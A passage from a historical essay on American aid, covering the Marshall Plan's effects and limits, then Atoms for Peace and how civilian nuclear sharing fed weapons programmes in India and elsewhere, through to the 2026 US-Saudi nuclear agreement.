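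The training covered basics such as maintaining machines regularly and tracking orders. More than 90 per cent of the firms adopted the new methods within three years and were still using them after 15. Other Italian firms hardly copied the methods, perhaps because managers rarely changed jobs. Giorcelli found in *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* that participating firms in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy reported productivity gains of 5 to 10 per cent a year, though the firms assessed their own results.

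These studies provide good evidence that particular projects in Italy raised output for years, and weaker evidence that aid helped governments settle the disputes that were holding their economies back. They do not support the idea that the sheer volume of American goods rescued Western Europe. Technical assistance of the kind Giorcelli studied received less than half of 1 per cent of the Plan's money, so the size of a transfer is a poor guide to how much good it does.

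### Whether the offer to Moscow was genuine

Marshall's offer was open to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but Eichengreen and Uzan doubt that Washington seriously wanted the Soviet Union to accept. The invitation suited European governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation with Moscow. The conditions made acceptance unlikely, because members had to disclose detailed economic information and let the United States influence their domestic policies. Truman would also have struggled to get billions for the Soviet Union from Congress, which he had recently asked for money to resist Communism.

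The Americans were keener to include Eastern Europe. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) reports that the Plan's designers hoped to draw some of these countries out of the Soviet sphere of influence and into Western Europe's economy. That gave Moscow a reason to refuse the Plan for them as well as for itself.

Soviet archives indicate that Soviet leaders first hoped the Plan might provide capital to rebuild their country. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, went to Paris in late June to meet his British and French counterparts. He wanted each country to list its own needs, but they insisted on a joint programme, and he rejected their proposals on 2 July. Romania followed Moscow's lead and turned down repeated invitations to the planning meeting of 12 July, as the Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* recounts. Czechoslovakia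 had already accepted, but Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow on 9 July, and its government withdrew the next day.

In September Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, told the United Nations that the Plan would bring Europe under American economic and political control and split the continent into two camps (*Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*). The speech was propaganda, but Soviet leaders seem to have believed much of it. Parrish and Narinsky's study describes them as well aware of their country's weakness and afraid that American money would undo their recent gains in Eastern Europe. American leaders feared Communist governments in France and Italy, so both sides thought they were defending themselves.

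Both powers helped to narrow the Plan's reach. The United States set terms that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept, and the Soviet Union then stopped its neighbours from deciding for themselves whether to take part. A more flexible Western position in Paris seems unlikely to have prevented the division of Europe, although some historians have argued that it could have. The two sides were already at odds over Germany, and the West would not accept Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe.

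### What the Soviet Union took from its neighbours

While American goods were arriving in Western Europe, the Soviet Union was taking goods out of the East. It dismantled factories in its zone of Germany and shipped them home, and for years it took part of what the remaining factories made. Hungary and Romania, which had fought on Germany's side, each owed $300 million in reparations, most or all of it to the Soviet Union. Soviet-controlled joint companies took a large part of Romania's oil industry. Even Poland, which had been on the Allied side, had to sell the Soviet Union coal at a small fraction of the world price.

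The economist Paul Marer estimated that Eastern Europe, mostly East Germany, transferred about $14 billion to the Soviet Union in the first decade after the war. That is close to the value of the aid the United States sent to Western Europe under the Marshall Plan.

The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people and much of its western industry in the war, and the Allies had agreed in principle that Germany should pay reparations. The American mainland was intact, so the United States could afford to give in a way the Soviet Union could not. Soviet losses help to justify reparations from Germany, but they do not explain why Poland had to subsidise its much larger neighbour.

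### Latin America and Asia

Latin American governments asked for a similar plan and did not get one. They had supplied the Allies with raw materials at controlled prices during the war, and inflation was now reducing the value of the dollars they had saved. When a reporter asked Truman in August 1947 about a Marshall Plan for the Americas, he replied that the hemisphere had had one for a century, the Monroe Doctrine, which was the American policy of keeping European powers out of the region.

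Marshall gave a fuller answer at a conference in Bogotá in April 1948, when he told Latin American ministers that their development needed far more capital than the American government could supply and that most of it would have to come from private investors. Truman asked Congress to let the government's Export-Import Bank provide another $500 million for the region, but as loans. The historian Stephen Rabe calculates that from 1945 to 1952 the 20 Latin American republics together received less American economic aid than Belgium and Luxembourg.

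There was an economic argument for treating Europe and Latin America differently. Europe already had factories and skilled workers, and a shipment of cotton or coal could restart an idle mill within weeks. Latin America had escaped the bombing but needed to build much of its industry from scratch. It still had a strong claim based on need, since Brazil's income per person was only about a quarter of Britain's. The Plan did indirectly help exporters outside the United States. Eichengreen and Uzan's figures show that it covered about $2.5 billion of Europe's purchases from other countries between 1948 and 1950, though the sellers received this money as payment for goods, not as a gift.

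In Asia, the United States gave the most aid to Japan, which it occupied. Japan received about $2.2 billion between 1946 and 1952 under programmes separate from the Marshall Plan, roughly three-quarters of it in grants. At first the aid was mainly meant to prevent hunger and unrest. As the Communists gained ground in China, Washington gave more priority to making Japan a strong economy and an ally. Japan agreed in 1962 to pay back $490 million.

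China received less aid per person than Western Europe. The law that created the Marshall Plan also provided for aid to China's Nationalist government, which was losing a civil war to the Communists. Congress appropriated $400 million, including $125 million that the Nationalists could spend on arms. The State Department put all American grants and credits to the Nationalists since Japan's surrender at about $2 billion. That was less than $4 per person in China, compared with about $50 per person in Western Europe under the Marshall Plan.

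In his inaugural address of January 1949, Truman proposed sharing American technical knowledge with poorer countries, in fields such as farming and public health, and encouraging private investment there. The proposal was called Point Four because it was fourth on his list of foreign-policy aims. It was much closer than the Marshall Plan to a general offer to the world, but it was tiny. Congress authorised at most $35 million for the year to June 1951, when the Marshall Plan had $2.25 billion, about 64 times as much. In December 1950 India asked for two million tons of grain to avert famine. Congress argued for about six months before approving a loan of $190 million.

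### The Netherlands and its war in Indonesia

Marshall aid reached Indonesia through the Netherlands, which was fighting to keep it as a colony. Indonesian nationalists had declared independence in August 1945, and the Dutch sent more than 100,000 troops to regain control. The Netherlands was one of the Plan's largest recipients, and the United States set aside part of the Dutch aid for the territory the Netherlands held in Indonesia.

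Even the Marshall aid spent in the Netherlands may have helped the Dutch war effort. Because American grants paid for wheat and machinery, the government could spend more of its own money on the army. This made it easier to rebuild the country and fight a war at the same time, although nobody can trace a particular Marshall dollar to a Dutch soldier, and the Dutch might still have fought without the aid by cutting other spending.

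In December 1948 Dutch forces captured the republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and arrested its leaders, including President Sukarno. Within days the United States suspended Marshall aid to the Dutch East Indies. It continued aid to the Netherlands itself, which it wanted as a founding member of NATO. Some senators wanted to go further, and early in 1949 Owen Brewster, a Republican, proposed ending all Marshall aid to the Dutch. At the end of March Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, warned the Dutch foreign minister that Congress might end the aid, and that the Netherlands could not expect military aid while the dispute continued.

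In May the Dutch agreed to let the republic's government return to Yogyakarta, and in December they transferred sovereignty over all of Indonesia except western New Guinea. The threat was one reason among several. Dutch troops were making little progress against guerrillas, and the United Nations Security Council had called for a transfer of power. American officials had also come to see the republic as a barrier to Communism after its army crushed a Communist uprising in September 1948. France, which was fighting a Communist-led independence movement in Indochina, faced no comparable threat.

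Under the settlement, Indonesia took over about 4.3 billion guilders of the colonial government's debt, worth roughly $1.1 billion. The Netherlands received about the same amount in Marshall aid, most of it as grants.

### How generous the Plan was

The strongest evidence of generosity is that the United States helped to rebuild its future competitors. It gave European manufacturers machines and showed their managers how American firms worked. It also tolerated trade rules that hurt American exporters. In 1946 it had made Britain promise not to use import quotas to discriminate against American goods. By 1950 it was encouraging European countries to lift quotas on one another's products while they kept many restrictions on American ones. It also put $350 million into a payments system that supported trade among them.

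American business also gained from Europe's recovery, because a richer Europe could buy more, though it also brought new competition. The Congressional Research Service says the Plan boosted American trade with Europe and increased American influence there. The grants were no less valuable to those who received them, but these gains make the Plan weak evidence of what a leading power will do when it expects little in return.

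The Plan's recipients had about 270 million people in a world of 2.5 billion, so it left out roughly eight people in every nine, including most of the poorest. Recipients did not have to be democracies. Portugal took part under António Salazar's dictatorship, while Spain, under Francisco Franco's, was kept out. Spain began to receive substantial aid in 1953, after it agreed to host American military bases. Yugoslavia, then a Soviet ally, refused to take part in 1947. Stalin broke with its Communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, in 1948, and by September 1949 the United States was lending Yugoslavia money.

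## 1953 to 1973: how Atoms for Peace spread nuclear technology

For eight years after the war the United States kept nearly all its nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred officials from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* describes a freeze on technology transfer and a rule that made new nuclear information "born classified", or secret by default. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to develop the first bombs. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1944 that the two countries would keep working together after the war, but most members of Congress did not know of the agreement when they passed the Act.

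The main exception was radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that doctors and biologists use to treat tumours and trace chemicals through the body. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, began sending them abroad in 1947. The historian Angela Creager (2009) describes them as political instruments that let the government show it was also using the atom for peace.

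### Eisenhower's offer

Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. By 1953 secrecy was hindering American companies and allies more than it hindered the Soviet Union. Britain and Canada were developing reactors that they might sell abroad. A history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributes the change of policy to Soviet weapons and this commercial competition.

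On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the American monopoly on atomic power had ended years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, give part of their stockpiles of ordinary uranium and fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard this material and allocate it for agriculture, medicine and, as a special purpose, electricity "in the power-starved areas of the world".

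The pool was also meant as a small step towards disarmament, since uranium given to it could not be used in bombs. Governments could start without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system, an issue that had blocked earlier talks. The plan suited the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Two days after proposing it, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

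### How the fuel pool shrank

The Soviet Union refused the disarmament part of the proposal. In 1954 Molotov also warned the American secretary of state that civilian reactors would produce material for bombs, and several countries later proved him right. The United States went ahead anyway, and that November it set aside 100 kilograms of fissile material for the future agency. According to the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954), American information officers were soon publicising the gesture as proof that Eisenhower meant what he had said.

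The Soviet Union later joined the negotiations. An international conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency was established in July 1957. By then the United States had raised its pledge to 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The United States matched both, which brought the three countries' combined pledges to 5,140 kilograms.

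The IAEA never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. Donors kept their nuclear material until a country needed it, and the agency arranged the supply. The agency's first project used three tons of natural uranium, which Canada donated for a research reactor in Japan. Meanwhile, the United States was planning to sell 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over 20 years to Euratom, the nuclear community of six West European countries, which was six times its main pledge to the whole world.

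Most sharing therefore took place through bilateral agreements with the United States. Officials first saw these as a stopgap. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) calls the early training and reactor schemes "interim" programmes while governments negotiated over the agency. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, gave the same explanation in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). It had taken nearly four years to create the IAEA and another three to develop its first system of safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of civilian material to weapons.

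By the time the IAEA opened, most interested countries could already deal directly with the United States, and the agency had little to offer them instead. A 1958 progress report to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*) explained that American law required the AEC to charge the IAEA much the same for uranium as it charged domestic users, so the agency could not offer a better price than a country could get directly. Israel planned in 1964 to let its bilateral agreement lapse and buy fuel through the IAEA, but dropped the plan within months.

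The choice of channel also affected how much power suppliers shared. Other countries had seats on the IAEA's board and could vote on its rules, whereas under a bilateral agreement the supplier set most of the terms. But the United States tried to limit the number of non-Western members on the board, according to an E-International Relations review of the historian Jacob Hamblin's book *The Wretched Atom*.

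### Reactors, enriched uranium and the route to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. When a uranium-235 atom splits in a reactor, it releases heat and neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other atoms. Reactors that use ordinary water need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235, because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to keep the reaction going. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water, a rare form of water that absorbs fewer neutrons, can run on natural uranium.

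A research reactor is a source of neutrons and generates no electricity. In a common design, the fuel sits at the bottom of a deep pool of water, which cools it and shields the people above. Scientists use the reactor to make radioisotopes by placing samples near the fuel, to test materials with beams of neutrons, and to learn how to run a reactor. Thailand's research reactor produced 1,000 kilowatts of heat, while Shippingport, the power station that opened near Pittsburgh in December 1957, supplied 60,000 kilowatts of electricity.

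Bombs can use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Fuel enriched to 20 per cent has already been through most of the work needed to reach that level, though a country would still need an enrichment plant to finish it. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 20 per cent, a plant has to remove some 965 of the other atoms, leaving 35 in total. Removing another 27 brings the uranium to about 90 per cent.

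The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in a working reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing means dissolving the used fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, and a civilian reprocessing plant can also supply a weapons programme. A French reactor of 40,000 kilowatts, running on natural uranium, made about 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. At that rate, a 1,000-kilowatt research reactor would need 20 years to make enough for one bomb, and longer if it used enriched fuel, which contains less uranium-238. The skills people gained from small research reactors were therefore a greater danger than the plutonium the reactors made.

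### How the United States shared

Congress replaced the old law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors and allowed exports under conditions. Under section 123, each recipient's government had to sign an agreement promising not to use American material or equipment for weapons and not to pass it on without permission. A congressional committee then had 30 days to review the agreement. The United States still needs a section 123 agreement before it can export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026).

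Thailand's reactor shows how the parts fitted together.

1. Thailand's agreement with the United States took effect in March 1956. It covered research but not power stations.
2. Thailand chose a reactor from an American company, Curtiss-Wright. The project cost an estimated $820,000.
3. The AEC awarded a grant of $350,000, the standard sum, and Thailand had to find the other $470,000.
4. American policy allowed the AEC to lease the enriched fuel, so that a country did not have to buy it.
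5. Thai scientists could apply for courses at American laboratories, and American inspectors had the right to check how Thailand used the fuel.

Information spread more freely than equipment. The 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva made many American technical papers public. In December 1956 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to release all information essential to the design, construction and operation of civilian power reactors. The State Department and AEC (1957) counted more than 1,200 visits by foreigners to unclassified parts of AEC sites, and were planning a conference in Brussels on reprocessing. The AEC also gave technical libraries to other countries, including communist Poland.

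The United States was more careful with fuel, at least at first. It limited exported uranium to 20 per cent enrichment, apart from small amounts for special purposes. In 1956 the price of uranium at that level fell from $25 to about $16 a gram. In March 1958 the AEC began to allow 90 per cent enrichment for research reactors if each load held no more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235 and the recipient accepted stricter safeguards. One reason was that American manufacturers had trouble making sound fuel at 20 per cent.

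In 1959 Lay forwarded another progress report, with totals for the programme up to the end of June.

| What the United States provided | Total by June 1959 | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements in effect | 43 | 41 countries and West Berlin |
| Grants for research reactors | 19, worth $6.65 million | 11 in Europe, 6 in Latin America and poorer parts of Asia, plus Japan and Israel |
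| Grants for laboratory equipment | 15, worth $1.36 million | 12 countries |
| Places on training courses | 1,021 foreign nationals | More than 800 others had individual training |
| Uranium-235 in exported fuel | 286 kilograms | Mostly Europe and Canada in the last nine months |

American companies had 17 research reactors running abroad and 16 under construction. The number of reactor grants had reached 26 by 1962, when the most generous period ended. But recipients paid most of the cost of their projects, since the first 19 grants covered only 14 per cent of it. Those 19 grants came to one two-thousandth of the Marshall Plan's $13.3 billion. The know-how passed on by training well over a thousand specialists was a larger gift than the grants.

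### What poor countries were promised and what they received

Eisenhower made his offer to power-starved countries before the United States had any civilian nuclear power stations. His administration decided what it was willing to export only afterwards, a process the historian Mara Drogan traces from 1953 to 1955 in *The nuclear imperative* (2016). By early 1957 the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were reporting that many developing countries had at first seen atomic energy as an immediate route to a better life. The agencies now thought those countries would not have much nuclear electricity for a long time, and concentrated on basic science, research laboratories and radioisotopes.

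Hamblin's *The Wretched Atom* (2021) gives a harsher account of the same shift, arguing that American officials promised poor countries abundance and then steered them towards farming and medicine. His summary of the book for Rorotoko (2023) lists plant breeding, food irradiation and water treatment among the projects they were offered, though most of the countries wanted power stations. Critics at the time spoke of "white" atomic energy for electricity and "colored" atomic energy for crops and health.

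The agreements support him. All 13 power agreements in force in June 1959 were with Western Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan or white-ruled South Africa. Brazil, Cuba, Peru and Venezuela had signed power agreements that were not yet in force, and India had no bilateral agreement of any kind. Euratom's members could draw on up to $135 million in American credit for power stations, with guarantees on the cost and life of their fuel. When India and Spain sought special help too, Washington could offer only a smaller scheme that deferred payment for fuel. It had also given up on a proposed nuclear centre for Asia because Asian governments would not contribute enough money.

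But there were good reasons for caution. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC for most of the 1950s, warned that "U.S. prestige would suffer a heavy blow" if badly trained operators let an exported power reactor blow up and kill thousands of people. Nuclear electricity was also too expensive. Coal was plentiful in Western Europe by 1959, and despite subsidies, the joint programme with Euratom had attracted only one proposal for a power station by early 1961. Poor countries with small electricity grids would have struggled even more to run such a station profitably. Much of the gap between promise and delivery was therefore due to the state of the technology, which Eisenhower had oversold to everyone.

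The substitutes were of mixed value. Radioisotopes helped doctors diagnose illness and treat cancer, and American equipment grants included radiotherapy machines. The case for atomic farming was weaker. E-International Relations' review recounts that American studies found radiation from atomic sources altered plants no differently from X-rays, which breeders already had. Scientists also disagreed over whether an irradiated Indian wheat, Sharbati Sonora, contained more protein.

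Even Japan, with far more industry, grew impatient with Washington. Matsutarō Shōriki, a newspaper owner who had promoted the American campaign there, turned to Britain for the country's first full-scale power station. Japan also chose an American company for a small demonstration reactor. Twenty years after Eisenhower's speech, India and Pakistan were the only poor countries with nuclear electricity. American companies built India's station at Tarapur, which opened in 1969, and Canada supplied Pakistan's.

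### Propaganda, markets, Soviet rivalry and arms control

American policy had several aims from the start. *Twenty-First-Century US Nuclear Power* (2020) quotes the National Security Council's 1955 goals, which included keeping the American lead, uniting the "free world" and stopping the Soviet Union from using peaceful atomic energy to win over uncommitted peoples. The council also wanted to maintain access to foreign uranium and guard against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

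Propaganda mattered a great deal. Hamblin calls the talk of abundance a "creative distraction" from the lack of progress on disarmament. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. In private, American officials came close to Hamblin's view. In 1957 the State Department and the AEC told the council that sharing the atom's benefits had made the American position more acceptable abroad during a campaign against nuclear weapons and their testing. American spending also reflected the importance of publicity. The United States expected to pay $4.6 million to take part in the second Geneva conference, in 1958, more than two-thirds of what it gave for research reactors in three years.

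In a 2006 article on Atoms for Peace and scientific internationalism, the historian John Krige adds that scientific exchange gave the US government intelligence about foreign nuclear programmes. A country that sends its engineers to American laboratories reveals something of its plans and may come to prefer American methods. This helps to explain why training was worth paying for even without an immediate sale.

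Commercial motives became more important as reactors came closer to being profitable. The United States had a large enrichment industry, so it sold fuel cheaply to make American reactors more attractive than British and Canadian designs that ran on natural uranium. Britain complained that the credit and fuel terms were unfair, and wanted to avoid a subsidy race. Some customers hesitated to buy reactors that needed enriched fuel because they would then depend on whoever could supply that fuel. India in particular, and to a lesser degree Japan, were reluctant to depend on the United States.

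Moscow announced its nuclear aid programme only in 1955, so Soviet competition cannot explain why Atoms for Peace began. The Soviet Union sold research reactors to five East European allies and China, helped Yugoslavia and Egypt to acquire them, and made offers to many other countries. American officials did not consider this a serious challenge in 1957. Still, Washington had a reason to keep its offer open, because a country it refused might turn to Moscow.

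American officials also hoped to limit the spread of weapons. Eisenhower had argued that other countries would get the knowledge anyway, and officials believed that countries using American fuel would at least accept inspection. They worked for years, against strong Indian opposition, to bring other suppliers and the IAEA into the same inspection system. By 1965 the agency had taken over inspecting American supplies in 12 countries, and the United States had opened several of its own reactors to IAEA inspectors.

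But Washington often compromised on safeguards when they conflicted with sales or alliances. It allowed Euratom to inspect itself under agreed principles, although the IAEA's director general wanted his agency to do the inspections, and it relaxed the limit on enrichment partly to solve a manufacturing problem. In early 1957, officials acknowledged that they had not yet carried out any inspections under the bilateral agreements. Arms control seems to have shaped the terms of sharing, but the wish for influence and good publicity better explains why the United States shared so quickly.

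By the early 1970s American officials were describing the AEC's aid programme as "essentially moribund". American reactors cooled by ordinary water were outselling foreign designs by two to one, but some of the allies the programme had helped were now competitors and wanted payment for their own discoveries. The US government could not withdraw its technical information on peaceful uses, because almost all of it was open to any country, but it could still refuse to supply enriched fuel.

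## 1974 to 2026: how nuclear sharing aided weapons programmes and was restricted

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied as foreign aid and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it insisted that the explosion was peaceful.

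### How India got its plutonium

Canada agreed in April 1956 to give India a copy of one of its own research reactors. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for design, manufacture abroad and supervision, and would train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials. The project cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million, according to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales. The United States agreed the same year to provide the heavy water, so the reactor was called CIRUS, for Canada-India-Reactor-United States.

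CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine itself, so no foreign government could shut it down by withholding enriched fuel. Neither supplier secured regular inspections. The agreement predated IAEA safeguards, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) points out, and Canada settled for an assurance of peaceful use.

CIRUS started up in July 1960. Four years later India opened a reprocessing plant on the same site, at Trombay near Bombay. The plant used a chemical process that the United States had made public, and an American engineering firm had worked on its design. India now controlled every step from uranium to separated plutonium. It could also take fuel out of the reactor early, before much plutonium-240 built up. That isotope makes a bomb harder to design. Canadian experts told American diplomats that India had irradiated some fuel lightly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium, and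 could make up to 12 kilograms a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*.

Canada had been worried since 1968, when it found signs that India might be developing a nuclear device. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, India insisted that it could use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not accept this reading of the 1956 promise. But the promise had not mentioned explosives, and the United States was itself testing nuclear charges for digging canals and releasing natural gas.

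Schneider (1974) wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a US cable sent on the day of India's test, that the United States had "a problem" if the plutonium came from CIRUS, because India did not share Washington's interpretation. Schneider found no deceit in India's public statements, which had referred to studies of peaceful explosions. The American role was less prominent in public. Paul Leventhal, then a Senate aide investigating nuclear exports, recalls in *Cirus Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that an official told him the test was Canada's problem, and that it took him two years to discover that the heavy water was American.

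Foreign help brought India the bomb sooner and at lower cost, though India had capable scientists and might eventually have built a reactor like CIRUS alone. CIRUS remained India's main source of weapons plutonium until a larger Indian-built reactor took over in the 1980s.

### What civilian help added elsewhere

American aid played a smaller part in four other weapons programmes, and other suppliers usually provided the technology that mattered most.

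| Country | American civilian help | Other help and the route to weapons material |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | A small research reactor at Soreq, under inspection | France helped build the Dimona reactor and a reprocessing plant; Norway supplied heavy water |
| South Africa | A research reactor, enriched fuel and training | South Africa built its own enrichment plant; France built its power station |
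| Pakistan | A research reactor and training | A Pakistani engineer took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands; China supplied a bomb design and enriched uranium; Canada built a power reactor |
| Iran | A research reactor, enriched fuel and training | A Pakistani smuggling network sold centrifuge designs and parts; China supplied uranium; a German firm began the power station that Russia finished |

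Israel began building the Dimona reactor in the late 1950s without a programme for nuclear electricity, and American intelligence took a few years to discover its purpose. South Africa and Pakistan did have energy programmes, which they used to justify plants that later made material for bombs. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them. Iran is not known to have built a weapon, but around 1990 it used its American-supplied reactor for secret plutonium experiments, which yielded only tiny amounts. In 2010 it said it was enriching uranium to 20 per cent to fuel that reactor.

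The training may have aided weapons programmes more than the reactors did, because engineers could use their skills at a secret plant that no inspector visited. The head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board credited much of his country's progress to American training and assistance.

### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, made the exchange of technology for restraint a general rule. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state that joins must give up nuclear weapons under Article II and accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material under Article III.

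In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members that can help others develop it to do so, taking into account the needs of developing countries. Article VI requires all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer reached much further than the Marshall Plan, since almost any state could join. But the promises made by states without nuclear weapons were easier to check than those they received in return. Inspectors can check whether these states have diverted uranium, whereas Article IV specifies no amount of aid and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. More than half a century later, all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have nuclear weapons. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory,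 and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out.

Article IV also created a problem for suppliers, because a member may legally build an enrichment or reprocessing plant under inspection, acquire most of what it needs for a bomb, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, though it had hidden much of its earlier work.

### New conditions on old contracts

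The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in direct response to India's test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012). Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and the group now has 48 members. Its guidelines, which are not legally binding, call for safeguards on exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The suppliers thus set limits on the technology that the treaty had promised, and most countries that depended on nuclear imports had no say in the first rules.

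Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Earlier agreements had required safeguards on what the United States supplied. Under the Act, a country that the treaty did not count as a nuclear-weapon state had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, or lose American nuclear exports after a grace period. The NSG adopted a similar rule in 1992.

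The change affected the fuel supply for India's power station at Tarapur. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply the station's enriched fuel for 30 years, and India had agreed to use no other. India let inspectors into Tarapur but would not open its other facilities, and it regarded the new demand that it do so as a breach of contract. In 1980 American regulators refused to license two more shipments. President Jimmy Carter overruled them, and the Senate allowed the shipments by 48 votes to 46. Supplies then stopped until a compromise in 1982 allowed France to take over as supplier.

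Tarapur kept running, and India neither opened its other plants to inspection nor gave up its weapons option. It tested again in 1998. The episode showed other buyers that Congress could override a signed contract with Washington by passing a new law. But if the United States had kept supplying India on the old terms, every other government would have seen that it could test a nuclear device and keep its fuel. The United States had good reason to penalise India, but it had left itself few ways to do so without breaking the contract.

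### India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India the civilian nuclear trade that the 1978 law had denied it, as part of a wider partnership. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. At Bush's urging, the NSG exempted India from its rule on safeguards in September 2008. Congress approved the agreement within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and it took effect that December.

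With Tarapur in mind, India obtained American support for a fuel reserve in case supplies were interrupted again. American companies gained less than they had hoped. By mid-2012 they had sold India no reactors, partly because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents. France had by then delivered 300 tonnes of uranium. The exception also fit awkwardly with the NPT, because India received the trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

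The United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter terms in 2009. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. It also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA that lets inspectors visit sites where a country has declared no nuclear material. Specialists called this combination the "gold standard". Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, counts a later agreement with Taiwan as the second to meet it. The Emirates still got nuclear electricity, from four large reactors it bought from South Korea, all of which were running by 2024. It also secured the right to seek easier terms if the United States gives them to another Middle Eastern state.

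It may soon have grounds to do so. In July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that requires neither of the two conditions the Emirates accepted. Those conditions had stalled the talks, which lasted more than a decade. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which opposes the deal, reports that it instead provides for extra inspections, with as little as two hours' notice, at sites covered by the agreement, but gives inspectors no new powers at other Saudi facilities.

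Under a proposed nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to as much as 20 per cent, most of the way to bomb grade, possibly with American technology, if a two-year joint study supports the idea. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Saudi leaders have said since 2018 that if Iran got a nuclear bomb, they would get one too.

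One argument for approving the deal is that a refusal might send Saudi Arabia to a supplier that sets fewer conditions. It has already sought bids from Russia, China, France and South Korea. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) favours approval with steps to reduce those risks. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points to commercial opportunities for American firms and more US influence over the Saudi programme during the agreement's 30-year term. That influence is worth less, though, if the United States has to give up its most useful conditions to get it.

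The agreement went to Congress in August, and lawmakers have 90 days to review and block it. On 1 December two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on their resolution of disapproval, but it seemed unlikely to pass both chambers (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). AGSI expected the deal to take effect later in December, but thought that the Congress elected in November, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could still obstruct it. President Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, which established relations between Israel and several Arab states, although the text of the nuclear agreement doesn't include that condition.

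### Does civilian aid lead to weapons?

India shows that civilian aid can help a country build a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) looked for a general pattern in more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them, even when the aid seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that aid lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more confident that it will succeed.

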